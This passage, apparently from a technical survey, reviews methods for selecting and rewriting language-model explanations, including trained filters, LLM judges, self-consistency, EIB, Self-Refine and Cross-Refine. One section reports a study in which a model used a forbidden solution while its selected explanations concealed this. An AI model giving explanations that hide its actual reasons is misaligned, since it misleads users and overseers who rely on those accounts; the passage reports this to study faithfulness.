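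Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act on them. But they say nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still depends on some way of testing faithfulness.

The positive result may also be limited to certain tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar prediction test on open-ended explanations of models' behaviour, where the predictor already had the full transcript. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model did not help any of the five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8. Training the models to explain themselves better made their explanations more specific but often wrong, which helped weak predictors and misled strong ones. Yet Qwen3-8B had an NSG of 29.2% in Mayne and colleagues' study, so a model's good score on patient records is little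 reason to trust its explanations of other kinds of behaviour.

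## Generating several explanations and selecting one

Repeated sampling gives different explanations, so a user doesn't have to settle for the first one. Wiegreffe and colleagues used this to improve GPT-3's explanations in three steps:

1. GPT-3 wrote one greedy explanation and four sampled ones for each item, with the correct answer in the prompt.
2. Three crowdworkers said whether each explanation was acceptable, yes or no.
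3. A smaller model, trained on these judgments, picked one of the five explanations for each new item.

### Why worse samples help

Sampled explanations are worse on average than greedy ones, but an item needs only one good explanation. The table shows what percentage all three annotators accepted.

| | Commonsense | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy explanations | 46.3 | 31.5 |
| Sampled explanations | 25.1 | 11.3 |
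| Items with at least one accepted explanation out of five | 79.5 | 51.2 |
| The same, if the five were independent | 83.1 | 57.6 |

The last row is a calculation. If $g$ is the acceptance rate for greedy explanations and $s$ the rate for sampled ones, the chance that at least one of five independent explanations succeeds is

$$1 - (1-g)(1-s)^4.$$

For commonsense questions this is $1 - 0.537 \times 0.749^4 \approx 0.83$, and for inference it is $1 - 0.685 \times 0.887^4 \approx 0.58$. The actual shares are about 4 and 6 points lower, so explanations of the same item tend to succeed or fail together. This would happen if some items are hard to explain. More samples would therefore help less than the formula predicts.

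Some of the increase also comes from chance variation in the ratings. If each annotator has an even chance of accepting each of five borderline explanations, at least one explanation will get all three votes 49% of the time, even though none is better than the others. No selection method could predict which one, so a perfect score by this standard is probably impossible.

### A filter trained on human judgments

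The filter was T0-3B, a relative of T5 with about 3 billion parameters. Its input was the item, the answer and one explanation, followed by "Is this explanation good or bad?", and a program chose the explanation that the filter rated most likely to be good. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a separate filter for each task on about 1,000 items. The table shows the percentage of times each method chose an explanation that all three annotators had accepted.

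| Method | Commonsense | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.6 | 14.7 |
| Highest probability according to GPT-3 | 52.0 | 32.0 |
| Filter that reads only the explanation | 47.3 | 30.9 |
| Full filter | 59.9 | 38.7 |
| Perfect choice | 82.0 | 52.4 |

(The figures for perfect choice differ slightly from the earlier 79.5 and 51.2, apparently because this test used other ratings. GPT-3's most probable explanation is nearly always the greedy one, yet it scores 52.0 here on commonsense questions and not 46.3.)

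The full filter closed about a quarter of the gap between GPT-3's own ranking and perfect selection on commonsense questions, and about a third on inference. It did almost as well on inference when new annotators rated the explanations, scoring 35.0% out of a possible 46.4%, so it had not just learned the original annotators' preferences.

The filter given only the explanation couldn't assess whether it supported the answer, because the input didn't include the question. It still did far better than random choice and almost as well as GPT-3's ranking, so surface cues such as grammar are enough to reject many bad samples. Including the item in the input added 12.6 points on commonsense questions and 7.8 on inference. With a smaller filter, T5-Large, the commonsense gain was only 5.6 points.

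A filter has to return an explanation even when all five candidates are bad. For inference, 47.6% of items had no candidate that all three annotators accepted, and these items account for more than three quarters of the filter's failures. For commonsense questions, such items account for less than half of the failures. A better filter would therefore help more with commonsense questions, while improving the results on inference mainly requires better candidates.

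Training the filter took about 15,000 yes-or-no judgments per task, or roughly $600 in wages at the reported rate of $0.20 for judging five explanations. Using one judgment per explanation would cost a third as much, and it worked nearly as well, with scores of 57.4% and 38.5%. Collecting judgments is cheap compared with writing thousands of explanations, but it loses some of the appeal of few-shot prompting, which needed only 115 written examples.

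### What people thought of the selected explanations

Wiegreffe and colleagues repeated their comparison with the datasets' human explanations, replacing GPT-3's greedy explanations with the filter's choices.

| Dataset | GPT-3 preferred, greedy | GPT-3 preferred, filtered | Human preferred, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 78.9% | 93.5% | 2.9% |
| ECQA | 45.7% | 70.1% | 19.9% |
| e-SNLI | 40.7% | 43.2% | 49.9% |

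With the filter, annotators clearly preferred the generated explanations to ECQA's human-written ones, after showing no clear preference without it. However, their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05), and the interface still hid the incorrect answer choices. The result on e-SNLI barely changed, partly because the filter replaced the greedy explanation for only 36.4% of the inference items, compared with 62.4% of the commonsense questions.

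When the greedy and filtered explanations differed, annotators also rated each one separately on the same -1 to 1 scale as before.

| Quality | Commonsense, greedy | Commonsense, filtered | Inference, greedy | Inference, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Support for the label | 0.5 | 0.9 | -0.2 | 0.5 |
| Acceptability | 0.3 | 0.6 | -0.5 | 0.1 |
| Grammar | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
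| Factuality | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Filtering brought the largest gains in new information and support for the label, where GPT-3's greedy explanations were weakest. For example, one question is where there would be an auditorium with a single person speaking, and the answer is a university campus. GPT-3's greedy explanation was about lectures and never mentioned a university, but the filter chose one that did.

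On commonsense questions, however, the filtered explanations were slightly less factual, even though people found them more acceptable. An inference item shows how people can accept an explanation with a factual error. In the premise, an officer is to the left of a large structure, and the hypothesis is that an officer enjoys coffee in a shop. The explanation the filter chose wrongly described the officer as "in a structure", but all three annotators accepted it.

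### Selecting with a language model

A capable language model can now choose between explanations without any training on human judgments, but it is easy to overestimate how well it does so. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four chatbot replies to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences in reply quality between prompts, which don't help in choosing between replies to the same prompt.

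Landesberg measures selection by *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's average} - \text{random average}}{\text{best possible average} - \text{random average}}.$$

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It used only about 20 different scores, so two replies to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and a program had to pick between them at random. When GPT-5 instead compared two replies directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The advantage was less consistent when choosing among four replies instead of two.

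By the same formula, the trained filter recovered 57% on commonsense questions and 64% on inference. These figures don't show that the filter is a better judge than GPT-5, because GPT-3's own ranking already recovered 42% and 46% on the same tasks, and the filter's candidates varied more obviously in quality than replies from modern chatbots.

Mathematical proofs are closer to explanations than chatbot replies, because a proof has to give valid reasons and not just a right answer. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each hard competition problem and selected one, which human experts then graded. Selection raised the share of correct proofs from 26% to 36% when the model judged each proof separately, and to 47% when it compared proofs in pairs in a tournament. Results stopped improving after about five candidates with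 separate judgments, but kept improving with tournaments.

Models also score explanations too high when they judge them one at a time. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had four open models write explanations for each possible label of 500 inference items, then score how well each explanation supported its label. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own explanations an average score of 0.85 out of 1 when shown them one at a time, but 0.65 when shown all its explanations for an item together. Discarding low-scoring explanations brought the mix of labels closer to the choices of 100 crowdworkers. This is evidence that a model can reject explanations for labels people wouldn't choose, but it doesn't show whether the model can find the best explanation for a given label, which is what Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted their filter to do.

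A judge that compares pairs well may not do well with a larger set. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of AI research agents and found that their accuracy fell when they had to pick the one sound candidate from among several flawed ones. Accuracy fell most when the judges had to compare how the agents had worked.

Language-model judges can rely on surface cues, just as the explanation-only filter did. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) wrote a rule that marks a proof correct only if the text contains a line of dashes and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". On proofs from Dekoninck and colleagues' collection, the rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. These cues mostly distinguish one problem or author from another, so they can't explain much of the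 gain from choosing among eight proofs by o4-mini. But they make a judge's accuracy on a mixed collection weak evidence that it can select among proofs of the same problem.

Using the same model to write and judge explanations may also make the judging less accurate. Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of four models judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. For the explanations of refusals described earlier, however, Arunkumar V found that leaving out each judge's own explanations barely changed the judges' accuracy. Those judges had explicit rules to check against, which may have made their own mistakes easier to see.

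A method that selects correct answers well may still select poor explanations. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a biomedical question-answering system that replaced majority voting with a language-model judge. The judge was most effective on exact answers, such as yes or no, which are easier to check against the source text. Dekoninck and colleagues found that when OpenAI's o3 gave the right final answer to a mathematics problem, only 59.5% of its proofs were valid, so selecting by final answer would have kept the invalid proofs too.

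### Agreement among samples

Another approach, *self-consistency*, samples several outputs and takes the most common answer. It can't choose an explanation directly, because explanations rarely have the same wording and several may support that answer.

Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, get round this by counting individual steps. A program splits each output into steps, merges the steps that mean the same thing, and records which steps support which. A basic fact gets a weight equal to the share of outputs that contain it. Any other step $c$ gets

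$$W(c) = \alpha(c) \max_h \phi(h),$$

where $\alpha(c)$ is the share of outputs that contain the step and $\phi(h)$ is the average weight of one set of premises for it. If 8 of 12 outputs contain a step and its best-supported premises average 0.5, its weight is about 0.33. The selected explanation consists of the best-supported steps leading to the answer.

With 12 outputs from four open models, this method gave the right answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for majority voting, and used about four times as many tokens. The benefit was a modest improvement in the explanations, as judged by a language model rather than by readers. Without knowing which explanation the method had selected, the judge preferred that explanation to another for the same answer with a probability of 0.61, where 0.5 would mean no preference.

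Outputs can also agree because they share a mistake, so agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that on questions with open-ended answers, models gave 43% to 65% as many different answers with reasoning turned on as with it off. Wrong outputs from a reasoning model are therefore more likely to agree. Weighting the votes by the model's confidence didn't reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

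### Selecting for approval and selecting for faithfulness

None of these methods checks whether an explanation gives the model's own reasons. A selector that uses only the text can favour explanations that hide those reasons. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B mathematics problems with the solution in the prompt and told it not to use the solution. Llama wrote up to 16 responses to each problem, and a *reward model*, which scores responses by how much people would like them, chose one.

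As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses in which the model acknowledged using the solution in the prompt fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The model was evidently using it, because accuracy was 15 points lower when the prompt contained an unrelated solution instead. The reward model gave correct answers higher scores but penalized them if they acknowledged breaking the instruction, so the highest-scoring response was a correct one that didn't mention the solution.

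Voting among answers doesn't clearly help either. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested self-consistency on 100 arithmetic problems, counting reasoning as faithful if the model gave a different answer without it. With five samples instead of one, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78% to 90%, while its faithfulness score stayed about the same. Claude Opus 4.5's faithfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.89, but taking more samples doesn't change how the model writes each one, so the increase probably reflects a fault in the measurement.

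A judge needs evidence from outside the explanation to select for faithfulness. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also ran the model without the forbidden information and included in the reward model's input whether the answer had changed. This made the model less likely to give misleading explanations in their two test settings.

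## Rewriting the first explanation

Selection can only return one of the explanations a model has already written, so it fails when none of them is good. A second pass that rewrites the explanation can cut a stray sentence, join two partial reasons or add a missing fact, although it can also add errors.

Li and colleagues trained a small model to do the rewriting. Their method, EIB, uses the *information bottleneck*, a principle from information theory, to separate what is worth keeping from the rest. Later methods instead prompt a language model to criticise an explanation and revise it.

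### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a rule for summarising something by keeping what helps to predict a chosen target and dropping the rest. EIB summarises the first explanation, with the question and its answer as the target.

Following the paper's notation, let $x$ now be the first explanation (not the item, as in earlier sections), $z$ the question with its answer, and $t$ the compressed form of $x$. The *mutual information* $I(a,b)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. Training minimises

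$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IB}} = \beta\, I(x,t) - I(t,z).$$

The first term grows as $t$ preserves more of the first explanation, so minimising it favours compression. The second term grows as $t$ becomes a better guide to the item. Because this term is subtracted, minimising the whole expression favours keeping that information. $\beta$ sets the relative weight of compression and prediction.

The earlier explanation of why interested students help a teacher included the remark "I am an old teacher". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the point about motivation takes up 6 bits of $t$ and supplies 3 bits about the item, while the remark takes up 5 bits and supplies none. Keeping the point about motivation changes the objective by $6\beta - 3$, which is an improvement if $\beta$ is below 0.5. Keeping the remark changes it by $5\beta$, which is never an improvement. If $\beta$ is above 0.5, dropping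 the point about motivation also improves the objective, so a large $\beta$ makes $t$ very compact but makes the item hard to recover from it.

The objective has two weaknesses as a definition of a good explanation. An explanation that just repeats the question and answer predicts them perfectly, so the second term does nothing to discourage restatement. Also, $t$ comes from $x$ alone, so it can't contain more information about the item than $x$ does:

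$$I(t,z) \le I(x,z).$$

If the first explanation leaves out a reason, no value of $\beta$ will add it to $t$. The model that writes the new text has to supply any missing evidence.

### How EIB produces a new explanation

The method has four parts:

1. **Encode.** A language model with fixed parameters reads the first explanation. Each of its layers contributes one vector, a weighted average of that layer's representations of the words.
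2. **Compress.** A small network turns each vector into a bell-shaped probability distribution and draws a random vector from it. The result is 12 vectors of 768 numbers each, which together are $t$.
3. **Keep what predicts the item.** GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, receives the 12 vectors in place of opening words and has to predict the question and answer.
4. **Generate.** GPT-2 Small receives the 12 vectors, the item and the first explanation, and writes a new explanation by greedy decoding.

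Nobody can compute $I(x,t)$ exactly, so training minimises an upper bound on it:

$$I(x,t) \le \sum_{i=1}^{12} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(t_i \mid x_i)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ is the standard bell curve. A vector that contains no information about the explanation can match this curve, which makes the penalty zero. A vector that encodes any detail has to depart from the curve, which raises the penalty. The penalty therefore limits how much information the vectors carry about the explanation, not how many vectors there are.

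Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001, but the pressure to compress may not be weak, because the penalty adds up over more than 9,000 numbers.

In the last step, GPT-2 sees the first explanation as well as the 12 vectors, so the bottleneck doesn't block anything. GPT-2 can still copy a useless sentence from the original, and the vectors serve more as a hint about what matters than as a filter.

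### Training on damaged explanations

EIB needs pairs of explanations for the same item, with a bad one as input and a good one as the target. Li and colleagues made 6,848 training pairs by damaging human-written explanations from five existing datasets, which cover science exams, fact-checking, common sense and a variant of natural language inference. A program applied two to four of the following operations to each explanation.

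| Operation | What the program does | Defect it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeats a phrase of up to four words, or a whole sentence | Restating without adding information |
| Replacement | Swaps some keywords for their opposites, or a sentence for one from another explanation | Wrong or missing evidence |
| Negation | Adds or removes a negation such as "not" | Evidence that contradicts the answer |
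| Shuffling | Reorders the sentences | Reasons in an illogical order |
| Infilling | Adds related but unnecessary text | Padding |

One human explanation is that water makes people wet in the shower. The damaged version attributes the wetness to "the high level of chlorine in the water" and adds a mention of a bath. The rewriter has to learn to remove both.

None of the training pairs come from ECQA or e-SNLI, so EIB needs training, but not on the target task. This is an advantage over fine-tuning, although EIB is less simple than prompting alone.

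The operations cover padding better than omission. Four of the five keep all the original content or change only a word of it. Only replacing a whole sentence removes a reason, so the rewriter is trained on few examples of supplying a missing one. Every training input is also damaged, so there are no examples of a good explanation that should be left alone.

### Ratings after rewriting

Annotators rated OPT-13B's explanations before and after rewriting, using the same 1-to-3 scale. The table also includes results for a filter that picks the best of eight candidates, both alone and followed by EIB.

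| Task and quality | First output | Rewritten | Filtered | Filtered, then rewritten | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA, factuality | 2.66 | 2.79 | 2.81 | 2.82 | 3.00 |
| ECQA, sufficiency | 2.02 | 2.17 | 2.30 | 2.35 | 2.83 |
| ECQA, conciseness | 1.73 | 2.59 | 1.77 | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| e-SNLI, factuality | 2.21 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.71 | 2.93 |
| e-SNLI, sufficiency | 1.85 | 2.09 | 1.83 | 1.97 | 2.79 |
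| e-SNLI, conciseness | 1.23 | 2.22 | 1.30 | 2.14 | 2.88 |

On ECQA, rewriting made the explanations about as concise as human ones but closed less than a fifth of the gap in sufficiency. Filtering raised sufficiency more than rewriting did but barely affected conciseness. This would be expected if rewriting mostly deletes text. Deletion can remove padding from any explanation but can't add a missing reason, which filtering is more likely to find because it has eight explanations to choose from. Using both methods gave the best sufficiency on ECQA.

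On e-SNLI, filtering didn't raise sufficiency, perhaps because few of the eight candidates contained a reason. Rewriting closed about a quarter of the gap. Factuality rose from 2.21 to 2.57, halfway to the human score, but the average length fell from 28 words to 14, so some of this improvement may be because a shorter text makes fewer claims.

The sufficiency gains are also hard to interpret, because a wrong explanation apparently scores higher than a copied one. A rewriter that turned copies into wrong explanations would therefore raise the average score.

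People preferred the rewritten versions overall. In direct comparisons, they chose EIB's explanation 66% of the time on both tasks. They chose OPT-13B's original 13% of the time on ECQA and 7% on e-SNLI, and the rest were ties.

EIB also improved GPT-3's few-shot explanations. On 100 ECQA items, conciseness rose from 2.33 to 2.79 and sufficiency from 2.58 to 2.70, while the score for new information stayed at 2.83. As with OPT-13B, most of the benefit was in conciseness.

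Li and colleagues tested whether the bottleneck itself matters by removing parts of the objective and retraining the rewriter. These are the results for filtered explanations.

| Version | ECQA, BERTScore | ECQA, words | e-SNLI, BERTScore | e-SNLI, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 85.35 | 27.2 | 86.41 | 13.0 |
| Full EIB | 85.86 | 16.6 | 87.16 | 15.3 |
| Without the term that preserves information | 84.47 | 20.1 | 86.62 | 17.6 |
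| Without the bottleneck objective | 84.44 | 23.2 | 86.46 | 19.7 |

On ECQA, when EIB was trained on damaged explanations without the bottleneck, its rewrites were less similar to human explanations than the first explanations were. This suggests that the bottleneck objective contributes. But the comparison relies on automatic scores, which Li and colleagues found to be poor guides to sufficiency and conciseness, and people never rated the versions of EIB with parts removed.

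### What the rewriter keeps, drops and invents

Some of the printed rewrites are clearly better than the originals. For the question about a first performance, OPT-13B gave a good reason for anxiety but then added a new question about nervous performers. EIB kept the reason and turned the added question into a statement that a nervous performer is afraid of what the audience will think.

The rewrites of the Latin celebration example, which had to show why the city can't be empty, are less convincing. The unfiltered version of the two that EIB received was "There are people. The inference is that the city is full of people." EIB only changed "inference" to "implication", so the explanation still lacked a reason.

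The filtered version repeated the false claim that the city is empty, introduced a "second example" and started to recite the premise. EIB removed the first two faults but kept the recitation and garbled it: "Premise is the celebrations of the latin celebration." It then added that people gather in the city's main square. Li and colleagues describe the result as factual and sufficient. The new explanation mentions people in the city, but the premise doesn't mention a square, and the explanation still leaves out the visitors and performers, whose presence shows that the city isn't empty.

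In another item, a woman in a brown jacket and jeans is kneeling on a brick road to take a photograph, and the explanation has to show that she is outside. OPT-13B correctly gave the reason that she is kneeling on the road, but then needlessly repeated the premise. EIB's version was "She is standing outside. She is wearing a black jacket and black pants." It is shorter, but it gets her posture and clothes wrong and omits the road.

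EIB's rewrite of GPT-3's baseball explanation also has a flaw that is easy to miss. GPT-3 correctly named injury as the risk, then added needless denials of the other four options. EIB dropped most of the denials but changed one into "Sore muscles are a risk in baseball." This is true, but sore muscles was one of the wrong options, so the new explanation supports an answer it should rule out.

Several of these errors replace a word with its opposite or remove a "not". EIB learned to make these kinds of changes in training, which may be the cause. GPT-2 Small is also weak at generating text by current standards, and a stronger model would probably not change a brown jacket to a black one.

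### A model that criticises itself

A capable model can revise text without training. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model in three roles, each with its own few-shot prompt:

1. The model writes a first output.
2. It gives feedback on that output. The examples in the prompt show feedback that points to a specific phrase and proposes a specific change.
3. It rewrites the output using the feedback, with all earlier versions and comments still in the prompt.

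The last two steps repeat until the feedback indicates that the output is good enough, up to a limit of four times. In one example, the task is to add up the numbers from 1 to $N$. The model's first program loops through them, its feedback is to use the formula $N(N+1)/2$ instead, and the new program does so.

The differences between the seven tasks are informative, although none of the tasks was to explain an answer. The table gives GPT-4's scores as percentages, but the metric varies by task.

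| Task | First output | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Solving a mathematics problem | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The sentence task resembles an explanation that omits evidence. Self-Refine helped a lot because the prompt lists the concepts, so the model can check its sentence against the list and find what is missing. In mathematics, nothing in the prompt shows where the mistake is. GPT-4 had little room to improve, but GPT-3.5 had more room and still stayed at 64.1%. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated that the model's answer was wrong, the gain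 rose to more than 5 points.

Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 cases from the code and mathematics tasks in which revision failed. In 33% the feedback put the error in the wrong place, in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix, and in the other 6% the feedback was good but the model failed to carry it out. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could revise well enough, but their feedback was often wrong. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, could neither give good feedback nor use it. Even with correct feedback, it often repeated its first output or made up a conversation.

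Revision also did better than simply sampling more. When ChatGPT wrote four outputs without feedback, people still preferred the refined output to all four.

### A second model as critic

A second model might detect mistakes that the first model can't detect in its own output. *Cross-Refine* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) tests this on explanations. One model, the generator, writes an explanation. Another, the critic, decides whether it needs improvement, gives feedback and suggests its own explanation. The generator then uses both the feedback and the suggestion to write a final version, with no further rounds.

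In one e-SNLI item, three firefighters come out of a subway station, and the hypothesis is that they are putting out a fire inside. The generator's first explanation was that the premise implies the hypothesis, although the label is neutral. The critic's feedback was that the premise doesn't describe what the firefighters did in the station, and the final explanation gives this as the reason for the neutral label.

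The experiments tested Qwen2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama3-70B on ECQA, e-SNLI and HealthFC. In HealthFC, the model judges whether a medical claim is true, given relevant sentences from a document. People rated explanations of ten ECQA and ten HealthFC items for coherence and insightfulness on scales from 1 to 5.

| Generator | Critic | ECQA, coherence | ECQA, insight | HealthFC, coherence | HealthFC, insight |
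|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | None (Self-Refine) | 3.15 | 4.10 | 3.75 | 3.90 |
| Qwen2 | Qwen2 | 4.40 | 4.05 | 3.20 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2 | Mixtral | 3.80 | 4.15 | 3.85 | 3.40 |
| Qwen2 | Llama3 | 3.65 | 3.20 | 4.20 | 3.80 |
| Llama3 | None (Self-Refine) | 2.80 | 2.35 | 4.35 | 4.10 |
| Llama3 | Qwen2 | 4.19 | 4.05 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Llama3 | Mixtral | 4.50 | 4.00 | 3.15 | 2.75 |
| Llama3 | Llama3 | 4.05 | 4.15 | 4.55 | 4.35 |

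On ECQA, every version of Cross-Refine produced more coherent explanations than Self-Refine with the same generator. On HealthFC, the results depended on the critic. Llama3 did slightly better as its own critic than with Self-Refine, but its explanations scored about a point lower on coherence when Qwen2 or Mixtral was the critic. Annotators also judged whether each explanation was free of misinformation. For Qwen2 on HealthFC, the average score was 0.75 out of 1 with Self-Refine and 0.25 with Llama3 as critic, even though Qwen2's coherence score was highest with Llama3 as critic.

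Wang and colleagues conclude that both methods perform poorly in medicine because general-purpose models have too little medical knowledge to give useful advice. The ratings only partly support this. With both generators, Self-Refine scored higher for coherence on HealthFC than on ECQA, though the annotators had no medical training and may have trusted explanations they couldn't check. Lack of knowledge also doesn't explain why a model does better when it critiques itself than when a much larger model does. Most of the mixed pairs also did worse on the automatic scores, so the difference probably isn't just an effect of the small sample.

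More importantly, the comparison sets Cross-Refine against Self-Refine but leaves out the unrevised explanations, so it can't show whether either method improved on them.

It is also unclear which part of the critic's advice helps. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2 on e-SNLI, removing the feedback and the suggested explanation in turn, and concluded that both are important. But removing either one improved the score on BLEURT, which measures similarity to human explanations. The full method scored -0.97, compared with -0.84 without feedback and -0.72 without suggestions, where higher is better. Only TIGERScore, which counts errors, was clearly worse without them.

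The final explanations were usually more similar to the critic's suggestion than to the generator's first version. When Qwen2 acted as its own critic on e-SNLI, the similarity was 0.85 to the suggestion and 0.45 to the first version. Much of the refinement may therefore consist of adopting the critic's explanation. That is fine if the aim is a good justification, but if the critic is another model, the final explanation is even weaker evidence of why the generator gave its answer.

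### Revising towards the model's own reasons

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) is the most direct test of whether revision makes explanations more faithful. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 items from each of ECQA, e-SNLI and ComVE, explained their answers, and revised each explanation three times. The feedback was either the model's own written criticism of its explanation or a list of the five input words that had mattered most to its answer. To produce the list, the researchers either asked the model to rank the words or measured its internal workings.

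They used the simple version of the word-insertion test, in which an explanation is unfaithful if an inserted word changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the word.

| Explanation | Unfaithful |
|---|---|
| First version | 54.8% |
| Most typical of 20 samples | 49.7% |
| Revised after criticism in sentences | 47.6% |
| Revised with words the model ranked | 37.2% |
| Revised with words ranked by attention | 36.0% |
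| Revised with words ranked by integrated gradients | 36.3% |

Attention and integrated gradients both measure a word's influence using the model's internals. The model's own ranking of the words worked almost as well, which suggests that these models can partly identify which words affected their answers but often omit those words from their explanations.

The size of the improvement is doubtful because a model can pass this test by repeating the whole input. The explanations got longer in every round, although the prompts called for a similar length, and longer explanations mention more words of every kind. The word lists make this problem worse because the prompt instructs the model to include the listed words in its explanation. A fair test would also count how often the revised explanations mention inserted words that made no difference, as Siegel and colleagues' test does.

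Length can't explain all of the improvement, though. Criticism in sentences produced the longest explanations but the smallest improvement, so the lists did direct the models to more relevant words. Wang and Atanasova didn't measure whether people found the revised explanations more convincing.

### Why a critic misses what the writer missed

Asking a model to revise its first explanation gives it another chance to use what it knows, but no new information. Whether that is enough depends on why the evidence is missing from the explanation.

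Sometimes the first explanation leaves out a fact that the model could have supplied. GPT-3 could surely have explained why the bladder is empty after peeing, but its explanation only restated the answer. A critic can notice the restatement and ask for a reason. A critic can also catch a false claim that a model makes to justify a hasty answer, since GPT-4 could identify most of its own false claims in a new session.

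A model's feedback won't supply a fact that the model hasn't learned. If it hasn't learned which university a senator attended, it will rate an explanation that names the wrong one as complete. A second model helps only if it has information that the first one lacks, and models trained on similar text share many gaps.

In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied finding faults separately from fixing them. They gave 34 models 1,000 hard problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. Each problem had a checklist of about ten things a good answer needs, and a model passed only if its answer had all of them. The models then revised their answers up to four times under different conditions.

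Claude Opus 4.1 passed 18.7% at first, 20.8% after revising on its own, and 98.4% after revising with a prompt that named the checklist items its answer had failed. Most of the other models also changed little when revising on their own, by between -2.5 and 2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 31.3% on its own and to 75.8% when given the checklist.

The models could evidently write the missing material once the feedback identified it. Some of this gain comes from the feedback supplying part of the answer, since a checklist item can contain the missing point. But Lee and colleagues also tested feedback that covered only half of the checklist. The models fixed those items and made little progress on the rest, so general encouragement to improve the answer wasn't enough.

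These were leading models in 2025, and their successors may be better at finding their own omissions. Newer evidence shows that the best models now act on clear feedback almost perfectly. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write texts that met constraints such as an exact word count or required words. After each attempt, a program reported every remaining violation. Within eight revisions, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the constraints in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%.

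Small models were far less reliable. Qwen3-8B hit the required word count and kept the required words in only 9.6% of cases. Starting from the same drafts, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 85.4% of such tasks and GLM-4 9B on 8.3%, so the ability to revise varies greatly even among models of similar size. Failed attempts often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

For explanations, this means a program should check whatever it can, such as the length or the presence of each required fact, and put the result in the prompt. Factual claims can be checked against a source document. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a homeopathic remedy helps against dizziness, and according to the document there is no good evidence that it does. The generator's first explanation included details of a trial with 124 patients that don't appear in the document. The critic called these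 details irrelevant rather than unsupported. The final version left them out, but a critic instructed to check each claim against the document could have given a better reason for removing them.

### When to stop revising

Each round of rewriting usually helps less than the one before. In Wang and Atanasova's study, attention-based feedback reduced the share of unfaithful explanations from 54.8% to 38.5% in the first round, and to 36.0% after two more. On Madaan and colleagues' task of writing a sentence with given concepts, the average score rose by 11.3 points in the first round, 6.4 in the second and 3.0 in the third. On their task of reversing a review's sentiment, however, the score rose by about one point in each round.

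Revision can also make answers worse. Between the second and third versions of DeepSeek-R1's answers in RefineBench, 19.1% of the judgments (apparently one for each checklist item) went from correct to incorrect, while 8.1% went from incorrect to correct. The model had already done most of its checking in the first attempt, and its reasoning in later rounds was much shorter.

Whether the text grows depends on the kind of feedback. Feedback about missing points tends to add sentences, as in Wang and Atanasova's experiment. A strong model told to be concise and keep all the content soon makes almost no further changes. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of research papers ten times each. With output randomness set to a minimum, the first revision changed about 6% of the text and the last 0.03%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored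 ten of the abstracts before and after revision. Their average conciseness score rose from 3.9 to 5.0 out of 5, and Gemini found no loss of technical accuracy.

Wu and colleagues suggest stopping once two revisions in a row change the text by less than 2% and its length by less than 3%. This saves effort on polishing, but it can't show that an explanation is complete, because a text can stop changing while a reason is still missing.

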